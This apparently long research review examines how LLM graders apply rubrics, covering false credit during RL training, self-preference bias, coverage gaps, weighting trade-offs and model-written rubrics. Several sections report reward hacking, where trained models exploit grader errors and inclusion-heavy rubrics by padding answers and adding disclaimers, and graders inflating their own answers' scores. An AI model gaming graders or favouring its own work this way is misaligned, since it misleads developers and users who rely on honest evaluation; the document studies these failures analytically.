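Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into six types. The study's examples are abstract, so the ones below are invented.

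| Type of error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing part | 32.9% | Gives the dose and the minimum time between doses | Gives only the dose |
| Incomplete list | 3.1% | Names at least three warning signs | Names two |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | Says when to seek urgent care | "Act if he gets worse" |
| Missing support | 16.6% | Advises against aspirin because of the risk of Reye's syndrome | Advises against aspirin without giving a reason |
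| Concept substitution | 8.3% | Recommends oral rehydration solution | Recommends water |
| Topic match | 21.1% | Says that a high temperature alone does not show how serious an illness is | Explains how to take a temperature |

The study's "implicit-as-explicit" category accounts for 34.6% of cases, but it includes missing support as well as inferred content, so that figure probably overstates how often graders credited implied content. For example, an answer that advises against aspirin without giving a reason doesn't necessarily imply one. The grader may have overlooked half of the criterion, the same error as missing one of two required parts. Only the inferred-content cases, 17.9% of the total, clearly depend on an inference premise.

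The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same and barely changed between subjects or over the course of training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect basic limits of checking answers against rubrics, rather than the weaknesses of one model. But the mix may also have looked stable because GPT-5.4 described very different cases in similar terms. Its instructions told it to explain why the grader "was fooled" and to name a structural requirement that the grader had failed to enforce. They gave it no way to answer that the criterion was ambiguous or that the panel had been too strict. GPT-5.4 was also a panel member, so it was explaining disagreements in which it had already given a verdict.

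### Were the credits really false?

A grader who passes an answer with a missing part breaks a written rule in the grading instructions. But the instructions don't cover crediting content that the grader inferred, so the panel's rejection of that credit shows only that its members preferred the stricter reading.

By contrast, *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) includes a German prompt for grading students' answers that tells the grader not to add implied statements and to choose the stricter verdict in borderline cases. The prompt still allows synonyms and standard abbreviations if their meaning clearly matches the criterion. A grader who gave credit for inferred content would be making a mistake under these instructions.

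Without such a rule, even experts can disagree badly. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that reasoned through a good-faith exception without naming the section of the law that contains it. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it 1 treated the missing citation as decisive, while the other two thought the reasoning largely made up for it. Three model graders credited the reasoning but took off marks for the omission. All three model graders named the section in their explanations, although the candidate hadn't.

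Strong models can also be too strict. In one case from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), an answer described GitHub's filters for code that matches public sources. Claude Opus 4.7 refused credit because the answer hadn't explicitly called the filters a necessary safeguard, although the reference label marked the criterion as met. If the models on a panel are all too strict in this way, their unanimous rejections will include some answers that deserved to pass. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a rejection must be unanimous to count, but the rates are lower bounds only if the unanimous rejections are correct.

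They did check the graders against human experts, using about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. The measure was macro-F1, which averages a grader's F1 score on "met" and "not met" verdicts:

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
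| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The strong training grader matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so when it gave credit and the panel refused, there is little reason to assume the panel was right. The 15% to 28% exploitation rates under the strong grader could mostly reflect disagreements between about equally good graders.

The case against the weak grader is stronger, because it agreed with the experts less closely and the HealthBench decline also supports that case. But it trailed the panel by only about three to seven points on this measure, and the experts had judged answers from older GPT-4 models. Nobody checked whether experts would reject the particular credits the trained models had learned to get.

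### Extra credit for a grader's own answers

False credit may also depend on which model wrote the answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer the same questions and grade their own and one another's answers. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and measured how often the grader marked them as met. They divided each grader's false-credit rate for its own answers by its average rate for models from other families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

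The first two tests needed no reference panel, because a program could check every criterion. One used simple instructions such as "no commas". Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 80% of its own failures and 62% of other models' failures, a ratio of 1.30. GPT-5's ratio was higher, at 1.47, but was based on seven false credits out of 32, so it could easily be due to chance. Most graders had ratios only slightly above 1.

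In the other test, graders predicted whether code would pass particular checks. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures but 1.9% of other models', a ratio of about 20. Part of this gap probably arises because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues counted only checks that both GPT-5 and one comparable model had failed, the ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the other model, which is still a large bias.

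Unstated premises could explain some of this inflation. A model that wrongly assumes something about a program's input while writing the code may well make the same assumption when checking it. It might also leave a warning out of a health answer because it takes the warning for granted, then grade the answer as if the warning were there. Pombal and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fit criteria such as "no commas", which leave hardly anything to infer.

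On HealthBench, where the reference was a majority vote of five models, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, after correcting for how lenient it was in general. The smallest Gemma model scored its own nearly 11 points too high. Llama 4 Maverick, however, gave false credit to its own answers less often than to others'. Self-preference was stronger on some topics, including emergency referrals, which the urgent-care criterion in the fever rubric covers.

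Using several graders reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, partly because the models make some of the same mistakes. On GPT-5's own code, a majority vote of five models from different families cut the ratio from about 20 to 4. On instructions that every model had failed, where any "met" verdict was wrong, the five graders' verdicts agreed more often than expected by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.308. A panel of models from different companies is therefore less independent than it looks, which is also a reason for caution about Mahmoud and colleagues' three-model panel.

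Self-preference can't explain their main result, because they trained a Qwen model and both training graders came from OpenAI. It would matter more when a model grades its own training answers. Pombal and colleagues expect it to speed up reward hacking in that case, but their experiments didn't involve training.

### When the rubric leaves things out

To test for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with those of the original model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On 304 (70%) of the 432 questions where neither comparison was a tie, the panel chose the trained model with the rubrics and the original without them.

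The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The proposed explanation is the coverage premise. A model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics by what they required. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, held 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the answer to be free of errors or to avoid something held only 8.6%. Adding material was therefore the easiest way to earn points, and adding too much carried little penalty.

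The trained model's answers fit this account. Their average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of inclusion criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the rubric-free judges rated the answers slightly less safe than before.

### Did the omissions make the answers worse?

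The rubric-free judges also had premises. Their instructions tell them to score factual correctness by counting false claims, so an answer with none earns a 7, one or two earn a 5, and three or four earn a 3. An answer with three false claims out of 30 therefore scores two points lower than an answer with one out of 10, though both are 90% accurate. The instructions also say that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

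The trained model doesn't seem to have become more likely to get any given claim wrong. As its answers met more of the inclusion criteria, they contained more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was essentially uncorrelated with the inclusion score (−0.008). The drop in factual correctness may therefore result mostly from length. Counting errors is a defensible way to judge medical advice, since one false claim about a dose can do harm however many true ones surround it. But it is a choice about how to weigh completeness against error, and the study has no human comparison showing that patients or physicians would make the same choice.

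The grader evidently contributed to the decline in quality too. When GPT-5.4 rated the outputs without a rubric, the overall score in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The rubrics were the same in each pair of runs. Some of the decline that remained with the strong grader could come from its mistakes rather than from gaps in the rubric.

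Results on HealthBench were in the same direction but weaker. The overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and conciseness dropped by 1.38 points instead of 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's better balance, with 22.5% of its weight on avoiding faults. That could explain why judgments with and without the rubric disagreed less often, but not why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because the HealthBench rubrics weren't used in training.

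Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on omissions is correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) ran a direct test with rubrics from the same collection, changing the rubric or the reward and training again. The untrained model scored 54.1 on the paper's measure of how appropriate answers were. Training on a rubric score still left it at 25.3 after the researchers had changed the weights, and making the answers 42% shorter didn't help either. Fine-tuning the model on example answers from the collection, without using the rubric as a reward, raised the score to 66.3. The damage seems to come from turning the criteria into a sum of points, and uneven weights explain at most part of it.

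*Rubric Dropout* kept the criteria unchanged but used a different random selection of them at each training step, so that no single criterion was always worth pursuing. Leaving out about half of them raised the scores the reference grader gave late in training by 2 percentage points in medicine and 7 in science. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than changing nothing. Each condition was run only once, so the smaller differences could be noise.

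Another possible fix is to add the missing criteria to the rubric. One comparison method in *Eat Your Precision* adds two to every rubric, requiring that each part of the answer be necessary and that each claim be correct and supported. These criteria address the qualities that fell most in the Scale AI study. But the grader still has to decide what counts as necessary, so a coverage premise has partly become a meaning premise. The grader must also notice false claims, and the Scale AI results give some reason to doubt that it will. A few of the rubrics in that study already required factual correctness, and the trained model met these criteria slightly more often than the original model did (39.1% against 36.2%), even though the same judges rated its answers as less accurate when they graded without a rubric.

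## What do graders do when the rubric does not settle which answer is better?

A grader can judge every criterion correctly, using a rubric that omits nothing important, and still be unable to tell which of two answers is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B makes one short recommendation. Each answer meets two of the four criteria:

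| Criterion | Met by | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | A | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | B | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting and loses by the same margin under the second. The rubric permits both weightings, so choosing a winner requires a premise about the trade-off, such as that people asking for directions want one clear instruction more than a list of options. Pan and colleagues call naming a winner without declaring such a premise *silent value completion*. The term describes the verdict, regardless of how the grader reached it.

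Gunjal and colleagues ask the grader for a single rating, which leaves it to decide how to weigh the criteria against each other. They told it to consider all the criteria "holistically" and to give a lower score to answers that violate several of them, but gave no guidance on comparing answers that violate different criteria. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also uses single ratings. Two graders each read the whole rubric and return one rating, and the training reward combines their ratings.

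### How to tell whether a rubric supports a winner

The earlier test for supported verdicts also works here, with weightings in place of readings. For each criterion $k$, let $x_k$ be +1 if only A meets it, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are level. A weighting $w$ gives each criterion a share of the total, so A's lead over B is the sum of $w_k x_k$. Let $W$ be the set of all weightings that the rubric permits. A's lead then lies somewhere in the interval

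$$\left[\;\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k,\;\; \max_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k\;\right]$$

The rubric supports A if the whole interval for A's lead lies above zero, and B if the whole interval lies below zero. Otherwise it supports neither. In the campus example, the permitted weightings run from the first one in the table to the second, so A's lead runs from −0.40 to +0.40 and the rubric supports neither answer.

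Suppose the rubric's author now adds that the first two criteria must carry at least 60% of the weight. A's lead is then at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so A wins under every remaining weighting. Pan and colleagues call this *explicit completion*, because the author has stated the premise that decides the comparison. Narrowing the set of weightings can settle an open comparison, but it can't overturn a winner the rubric already supported, since all the remaining weightings already favoured that winner.

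If the rubric's author specifies only that every criterion counts for something, a grader can justify calling one answer better only if it is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. This condition is called *strict Pareto dominance*. If an answer is better on four criteria and worse on the fifth, the grader cannot pick a winner, because the fifth might matter more than the other four together.

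### Graders that pick a winner anyway

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether model graders withhold a verdict when they should. It has 4,200 pairs of answers to 700 simple tasks, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger. A program checks every answer for correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. One answer dominates the other in 2,566 pairs, the two are level in 289, and the criteria conflict in the remaining 1,345. In one conflicting pair, both answers correctly give 66, but one leaves out a supporting fact and the other exceeds the word limit.

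In the main version of the test, the graders never saw the answers or even the names of the criteria. They received a list showing which answer each criterion favoured, and only had to apply the strict Pareto rule. The instructions told them to return "underdetermined" for any conflict and banned weights, priorities and majority voting. Six open-weight models, none of them reasoning before answering, made no mistakes on the pairs without a conflict. On the conflicts, all six named winners that the rule didn't support:

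| Grader | Conflicts given a winner | Share of 1,345 | Same winner after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 | 81.1% | 176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 | 25.7% | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 | 22.4% | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 | 17.6% | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 | 10.4% | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 | 8.8% | 0 |

The last column comes from repeating the test with answers A and B swapped. Only 577 of the 2,233 winners stayed the same after the swap. In 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B picked whichever answer came first, and Mistral-Small-24B named a winner only when the answer ahead on more criteria came first. In all 577 stable choices, the graders picked the answer ahead on more criteria, which is the majority rule that the instructions had banned.

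These graders didn't know the criteria, so they can't have been preferring one criterion to another, such as correctness to brevity. They failed to follow a rule, and where their choices were stable, those choices matched a simple count.

Reasoning almost eliminates the problem. Pan and colleagues gave three models every possible combination of results on five criteria, in both orders and three formats, with repeated runs. The models named a winner in 2 of 9,720 conflict judgments with reasoning on and in 2,075 with it off. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B named winners in 79% of conflicts when the results appeared as a list of labels, but in only 8% when they appeared as a table. The high rates for the six graders are therefore weak evidence about a current reasoning model that has the rule and the correct criterion scores, and a few lines of code could apply the rule to those scores instead.

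### When nobody states a rule for conflicts

Most rubrics don't include a strict Pareto rule. To test a stronger grader without one, Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, a commercial reasoning model, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs from TradeoffBench, each in both orders. When the instructions included the rule, the model never named a winner. They then removed the rule and asked the model to compare the answers on each criterion and give an overall assessment. It named a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations, although it could still answer "underdetermined". In 119 of those 176, it stated no premise that would justify the choice.

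The verdicts again look like the result of counting how many criteria each answer won. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 5% of presentations in which each answer won one criterion, 66% of those with a 2–1 split, and 96% of those with a 4–1 split. Whenever it named a winner after an uneven split, it chose the answer that had won more criteria. The researchers found an explicit premise in 52 verdicts, and 33 of those premises were about the number of criteria won.

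The instructions may partly explain why the model often gave no reason, since they allowed an explanation but didn't require one. Of the 119 verdicts, 52 came with no prose at all. The same model also compared 73 pairs of real chatbot answers. It found 37 conflicts there, named a winner in 36 and stated a premise in 29. It left these comparisons open less often, but it usually gave a reason that a reader could dispute.

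Equal weighting isn't a safe default when a rubric lists criteria without weights, because it can produce results no rubric author would intend. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that names the wrong city as the capital of France but has a heading and a friendly closing scores higher, with equal weights, than one that correctly names Paris. The argument for equal weighting is that an unweighted list looks like a checklist, and people usually assume that the items on a checklist count equally. On this view, a grader who counts the criteria is recovering a premise the rubric left unstated.

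However, the same example suggests that strict Pareto dominance is too cautious. It would leave the comparison open because the wrong answer has a heading, but a sensible set of permitted weightings would not let headings matter more than facts. Pan and colleagues tried a set in which correctness weighs at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as anything else. It settles 496 of the 1,345 conflicts and leaves 849 open.

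The researchers didn't tell the graders about this ordering. If the instructions hadn't banned priorities, a grader that put correctness first in those 496 cases would have been inferring a premise that most rubric authors share. Picking a winner is harder to defend in the other 849 cases, but the six open-weight graders did so in 97% to 100% of them when an ordinary prompt asked which answer was better overall and allowed a tie.

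### Verdicts that a grader's own scores don't explain

When a grader scores each criterion and then gives an overall verdict, the scores ought to account for the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, checked this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four model graders compared answers with those of a reference model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. The researchers looked for the weights that best reproduced each grader's overall verdicts:

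$$\text{overall verdict} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{correctness} + \dots + \beta_5 \times \text{style} + \text{error}$$

They also tried a more flexible equation in which criteria could interact. The better equation left 26% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it left 71% unexplained with reasoning on and around 90% with reasoning off.

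The study's design probably inflates all these figures, including the last, which taken at face value means that DeepSeek's verdicts had almost nothing to do with its own scores. The prompt told graders to think about how to weight the criteria "for this particular task". A grader that puts correctness first for a medical question and style first for a poem is following that instruction, but no single set of weights will reproduce both verdicts.

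Missing data is another problem, because the software recorded "no preference" when it couldn't find a score in a grader's output. This affected 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores but 8% to 40% of DeepSeek's, depending on the setup. Each tie recorded this way weakens the statistical link between scores and verdict, so some of DeepSeek's apparent incoherence may come from the software's failure to read its output.

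Feuer and colleagues also found that scores on different criteria rose and fell together, with rank correlations often above 0.93. They conclude that the graders could hardly tell the criteria apart. That may be true, but one set of models they compared ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A much better model is likely to be better on most criteria, which would produce high correlations even with a perfect grader.

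Despite these problems, the study shows that publishing criterion scores doesn't make an overall verdict transparent. The scores were only loosely connected to individual verdicts, and readers of the final leaderboard would not see this. When the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, the criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variation in the ratings.

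An older study questioned how much graders use a rubric at all. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) varied the instructions while keeping the answers the same, and measured how closely the models' scores tracked human ratings on eight datasets. One prompt asked only for a judgment of quality, another named the criterion, and a third added a definition and a description of what each score meant. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with human ratings was 0.414 with the general prompt and 0.468 with the criterion's name, and adding the definition and score descriptions raised it only to 0.469. The same addition raised Llama 3 8B's correlation from 0.294 to 0.352 but lowered Phi-3-Medium's from 0.367 to 0.334.

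Full rubrics helped most with criteria about how engaging an answer was, where a model's default standard for good writing is a poor guide. They also raised the correlation with human ratings for harmlessness from 0.749 to 0.928. Perhaps describing a familiar quality such as fluency added nothing because the models already applied the same standard as the human raters. Or perhaps the models ignored the description and used their own standard, which happened to match. The correlation can't show which explanation is right. The models are also long out of date, so the study is mainly useful as an early warning that a model given a detailed rubric may not score by it.

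### Why following the rule does not secure agreement with people

A grader can apply a rule perfectly and still reach a verdict that the intended person would reject. Pan and colleagues show this without a model grader, using data from MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers. Four people judged each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and said which answer they preferred overall.

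The researchers applied the strict Pareto rule to one person's criterion judgments and compared the winner with that person's overall preference. The two differed in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). The researchers then replaced the person's criterion judgments with the average of the other three people's, keeping everything else the same, and the two differed in 780 cases (28.8%). Averaging did not cause the increase, because using one other person's judgments gave a similar rate of 29.9% on a slightly smaller set.

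Like those other people, a model grader uses its own view of how truthful or helpful each answer is. If that view differs from the intended person's, no rule for combining the scores will correct the verdict. The 0.6% figure is probably too favorable, though, because the same person made both kinds of judgment and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

A grader can miss a conflict between criteria when it scores them. Pan and colleagues took 23 MultiPref pairs in which different criteria favoured different answers, and all four people agreed on which answer each criterion favoured. They gave four reasoning models these pairs and the strict Pareto rule. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46. Both models followed the rule, since each winner dominated on the model's own scores, but those scores missed an advantage that all four people saw in the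 other answer.

People also weigh criteria differently. On 7 of those 23 pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better overall, despite agreeing on which answer did better on every criterion. On 4 of the 7, some raters preferred opposite answers even though their criterion scores also matched in strength. The sample is small, but it shows that a complete and accurate set of scores may not be enough to predict which answer a given person would choose.

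### What a declared trade-off gains and costs

When an application needs a winner, the evaluator has to declare a premise. Pan and colleagues measured the effect of doing so on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared models on four criteria (task performance; communication style; interaction; and trust, ethics and safety) and chose an overall winner. Strict Pareto dominance decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. They then declared that each criterion must carry between 20% and 40% of the weight.

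That premise settles every 3–1 split. Even if the lone opposing criterion has the maximum 40% of the weight, the other three share 60%, which leaves a lead of 0.2. It doesn't settle a 2–1 split with the fourth criterion level, because the opposing criterion could have 40% and the two favourable ones 20% each, which leaves no lead. Coverage rose by 2.5 percentage points to 80.5%.

Equal weights would also settle the 2–1 splits. The table shows how often each kind of verdict went against the rater's own overall choice; it excludes raters with no overall favourite. The last error rate is calculated from the study's counts.

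| Split between the four criteria | Premise that decides it | Comparisons decided | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None against the winner | Every criterion counts for something | 23,732 | 0.9% |
| 3–1 | Each criterion has 20% to 40% of the weight | 756 | 3.9% |
| 2–1, with one level | All criteria have equal weight | 2,222 | 13.1% |

Verdicts that need a stronger premise match people's choices less often. The 2–1 splits make up 8% of the comparisons decided but 54% of the errors, so they would be good candidates for human review when time is limited. Still, the raters preferred the answer that won on more criteria about 87% of the time. Counting criteria describes their preferences fairly well, even though the rubric doesn't require it.

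Pan and colleagues also tried a premise that lets the trust, ethics and safety criterion carry up to 55% of the weight. This premise doesn't settle a 3–1 split when safety is the lone criterion on one side, because the other three may together carry only 45%. In such splits, raters sided with safety in 14 of 225 comparisons, or 6%. When the lone criterion was something else, they sided with it in 14 of 498, or 3%. So the raters gave safety a little extra weight but seldom let it override the other three criteria. A developer may well want a benchmark to be stricter than its users, in which case disagreement with them is not necessarily a mistake.

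If nobody can state sensible limits on the weights, an evaluator can try to infer them from a person's past choices. For each of 80 MultiPref raters, the researchers took up to four earlier comparisons in which the criteria conflicted and kept only the weightings that fitted the rater's preferences. This decided another 110 of 4,847 comparisons. The rater had an overall preference in 106 of these, and 16 of those verdicts (15%) were wrong. For two raters, no weighting fitted all their earlier choices.

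### Do published weights settle the matter?

Many rubrics specify weights. Only one weighting is then permitted, so the interval shrinks to a single number and every comparison has either a winner or an exact tie. Trade-off premises may still be a problem for these rubrics.

Published weights are an improvement because they apply the same trade-off to every answer, and anyone can see and challenge it. But they settle comparisons by fixing a premise that the author may never have argued for. Under the fever rubric's weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that only explains the dose ties with a short one that only covers urgent care. The first answer would win if the dose weight were 6, and the second would win if the urgent care weight were 4 instead, yet few authors could explain why they chose 5, 3 and 2 over 5, 4 and 2.

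Asking experts to check the weights only partly solves the problem. All three versions of the fever rubric put the criteria in the same order, so the ordering check in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* can't show which weights are right. The paper also proposes measuring *failure score retention*, the largest share of the score an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion. If urgent care is essential, an otherwise perfect answer that omits it still scores 70%. A paediatrician who finds that absurd has a good reason to change the weights, but she is relying on her own view of how serious the omission is.

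A grader might think that no amount of good advice on the dose can make up for failing to mention urgent care. In a weighted sum, though, enough success on other criteria can offset any failure. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that letting one failure veto an answer requires a separate rule.

Weights don't always come from a person's judgment. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists methods that learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations between criteria, or adjust them during training. Weights learned from preferences reflect the trade-offs of whoever supplied the preferences. Correlations show which criteria tend to go together, not how important they are.

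According to the same paper, equal weights can have unequal effects. Some systems score each criterion by the grader's confidence that it is met, instead of a yes or no. Suppose meeting one criterion raises that confidence from 0.1 to 0.9, while meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6. If their published weights are equal, meeting the first raises the score four times as much as meeting the second.

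Some evidence suggests that all this makes little difference in practice. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the verdict on each one fixed, and changed only how the verdicts were weighted and combined. No approach was consistently more accurate, and one alternative weighting gained just 0.27 percentage points with one of the graders. This would be expected if conflicts are uncommon, because weights can change the winner only when criteria disagree. In HUMAINE, the criteria conflicted in between 10% and 22% of comparisons, so even drastic changes to the weights would leave most winners the same.

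However, an average over all comparisons can hide large changes in that minority. Accuracy cannot show that a set of weights is justified either, because whoever supplied the reference labels also had to decide what to do when the criteria conflicted.

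## Can models work out requirements that nobody wrote down?

In most of the work described so far, the grader received a finished rubric. Writing one for every question is expensive, so many grading systems have a model write the rubric and then apply it. The model must work out what the user wanted but didn't mention. For example, someone who asks for a walking tour for elderly people presumably wants rest breaks and accessible routes.

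That example comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compares model-written rubrics with human-written ones for the same requests. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets, each labeled with the answer people preferred. The pairs cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following, and safety.

The rubric writers saw only the request, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the winning answer. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their drafts, keeping only criteria that had consensus. Most of the final rubrics have four to six yes-or-no items.

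### Whose rubric picks the better answer?

Model graders had to choose the preferred answer in each pair, using no rubric, a rubric they wrote themselves, or the human rubric. The figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly, and guessing would score 50.

| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
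| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

On average, graders were about 26 points more accurate with the human rubric than with their own. (The study reports a gain of 27.3 points for GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's two accuracies differ by 28.3.) Writing a rubric raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 19 points and the other models' by only 1.6 to 6.5.

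More computation didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% as it sampled more rubrics, up to 32, and repeatedly revising its rubric made almost no difference. But it reached 75.4% when it was given two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric.

The weakness seems to come more from the rubrics than from the graders. On a sample of 100 pairs, people chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini.

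The gap also varies with the type of request, as the results for Gemini 3 Flash show:

| Type of request | Share of pairs | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 8.8% | 74.2 | 85.5 | 11.3 |
| Science and mathematics | 23.8% | 65.2 | 84.4 | 19.2 |
| Chat | 36.5% | 54.4 | 82.1 | 27.7 |
| Coding | 23.9% | 59.0 | 88.2 | 29.2 |
| Safety | 7.0% | 25.3 | 91.3 | 66.0 |

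The gap is smallest for instruction following, where the request probably states most of the requirements. It is largest for safety, where the main requirement is often to refuse. For example, one user asked for a detailed description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human rubric required a refusal, while the model's rubric required sensory detail about the neck stump and feet.

The model might have thought of refusing if it had been prompted differently. The prompt for writing rubrics asked for a checklist of whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives" in the request. Its examples of implicit constraints were answering every sub-question and maintaining context, and it didn't mention safety. A model that followed this prompt literally would produce the kind of rubric the study criticises. But safety accounts for only about 4.6 points of Gemini's 27-point gap,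 so most of the gap needs another explanation.

### The savings question

In another case, a user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". Answer A contains a request for the missing interest rate and no calculation. Answer B contains a figure based on an assumed rate of 3%.

The rate matters a great deal. A single deposit of 120,000, compounded yearly for 30 years, grows to

$$120{,}000 \times 1.03^{30} \approx 291{,}000$$

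At 5%, it would grow to about 519,000. If the user meant to save 120,000 every year, the total at 3% would be about 5.7 million. Nothing in the question favours any of these readings, so Answer B has added a context premise.

The human rubric requires an answer to identify the missing variables, avoid a specific calculation based on guessed values, and ask the user for the information, so Answer A wins. The model's rubric instead requires correct arithmetic at the assumed rate, so Answer B wins and Answer A fails for not giving a number. Because the model's rubric contains the same unstated premise as Answer B, even a careful grader who follows it will enforce that premise.

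The human rubric recovers the unstated premise that the question can't be answered without a rate. But it may also add a premise that isn't in the question, that an answer shouldn't use example rates. Suppose Answer C asks for the rate and also shows what a single deposit would become at 1%, 3% and 5%, clearly labelled as examples. It would probably fail the second criterion, although many users would find it the most helpful of the three answers.

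A similar reversal occurred when a user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB and "to handle all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to state that covering all cases is unrealistic and to define a smaller set that the code would support. The model's rubric assumed full coverage was possible and required particular software libraries that the user hadn't requested. It therefore favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle everything over one that stated its limits.

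### How many human criteria did the models find?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria generated by five existing rubric-writing methods with the human criteria. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The best of them, CheckEval, has an advantage because it starts from broad criteria that people have written.

Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The study calls this share the "hallucination rate", but an unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong. To count as a match, two criteria had to accept and reject essentially the same answers. If a physician wrote "tells the parent to seek urgent care for a rash that does not fade under pressure", a sensible generated criterion requiring "warning signs" would be too broad to match.

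Longer rubrics are also bound to have more unmatched criteria. Suppose the human rubric has five criteria and the model's has 15. Even if the model found all five and stated each of them once, ten of its 15 criteria (67%) would count as hallucinations. Three of the five methods wrote more than 13 criteria on average.

A separate analysis in the same study gives a more useful estimate. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the user's request, with the lowest rating reserved for irrelevant or invented requirements. It gave that rating to 17.9% of the models' criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The models wrote unnecessary criteria more often than humans did, but far less often than the hallucination rates suggest.

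The matching was only moderately reliable. Human annotators checked 200 generated criteria and agreed with the matching model on 79% of them. If the annotators and the model each found matches for about 30% of the criteria, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, so kappa would be about 0.5.

### Errors that remain with a human rubric

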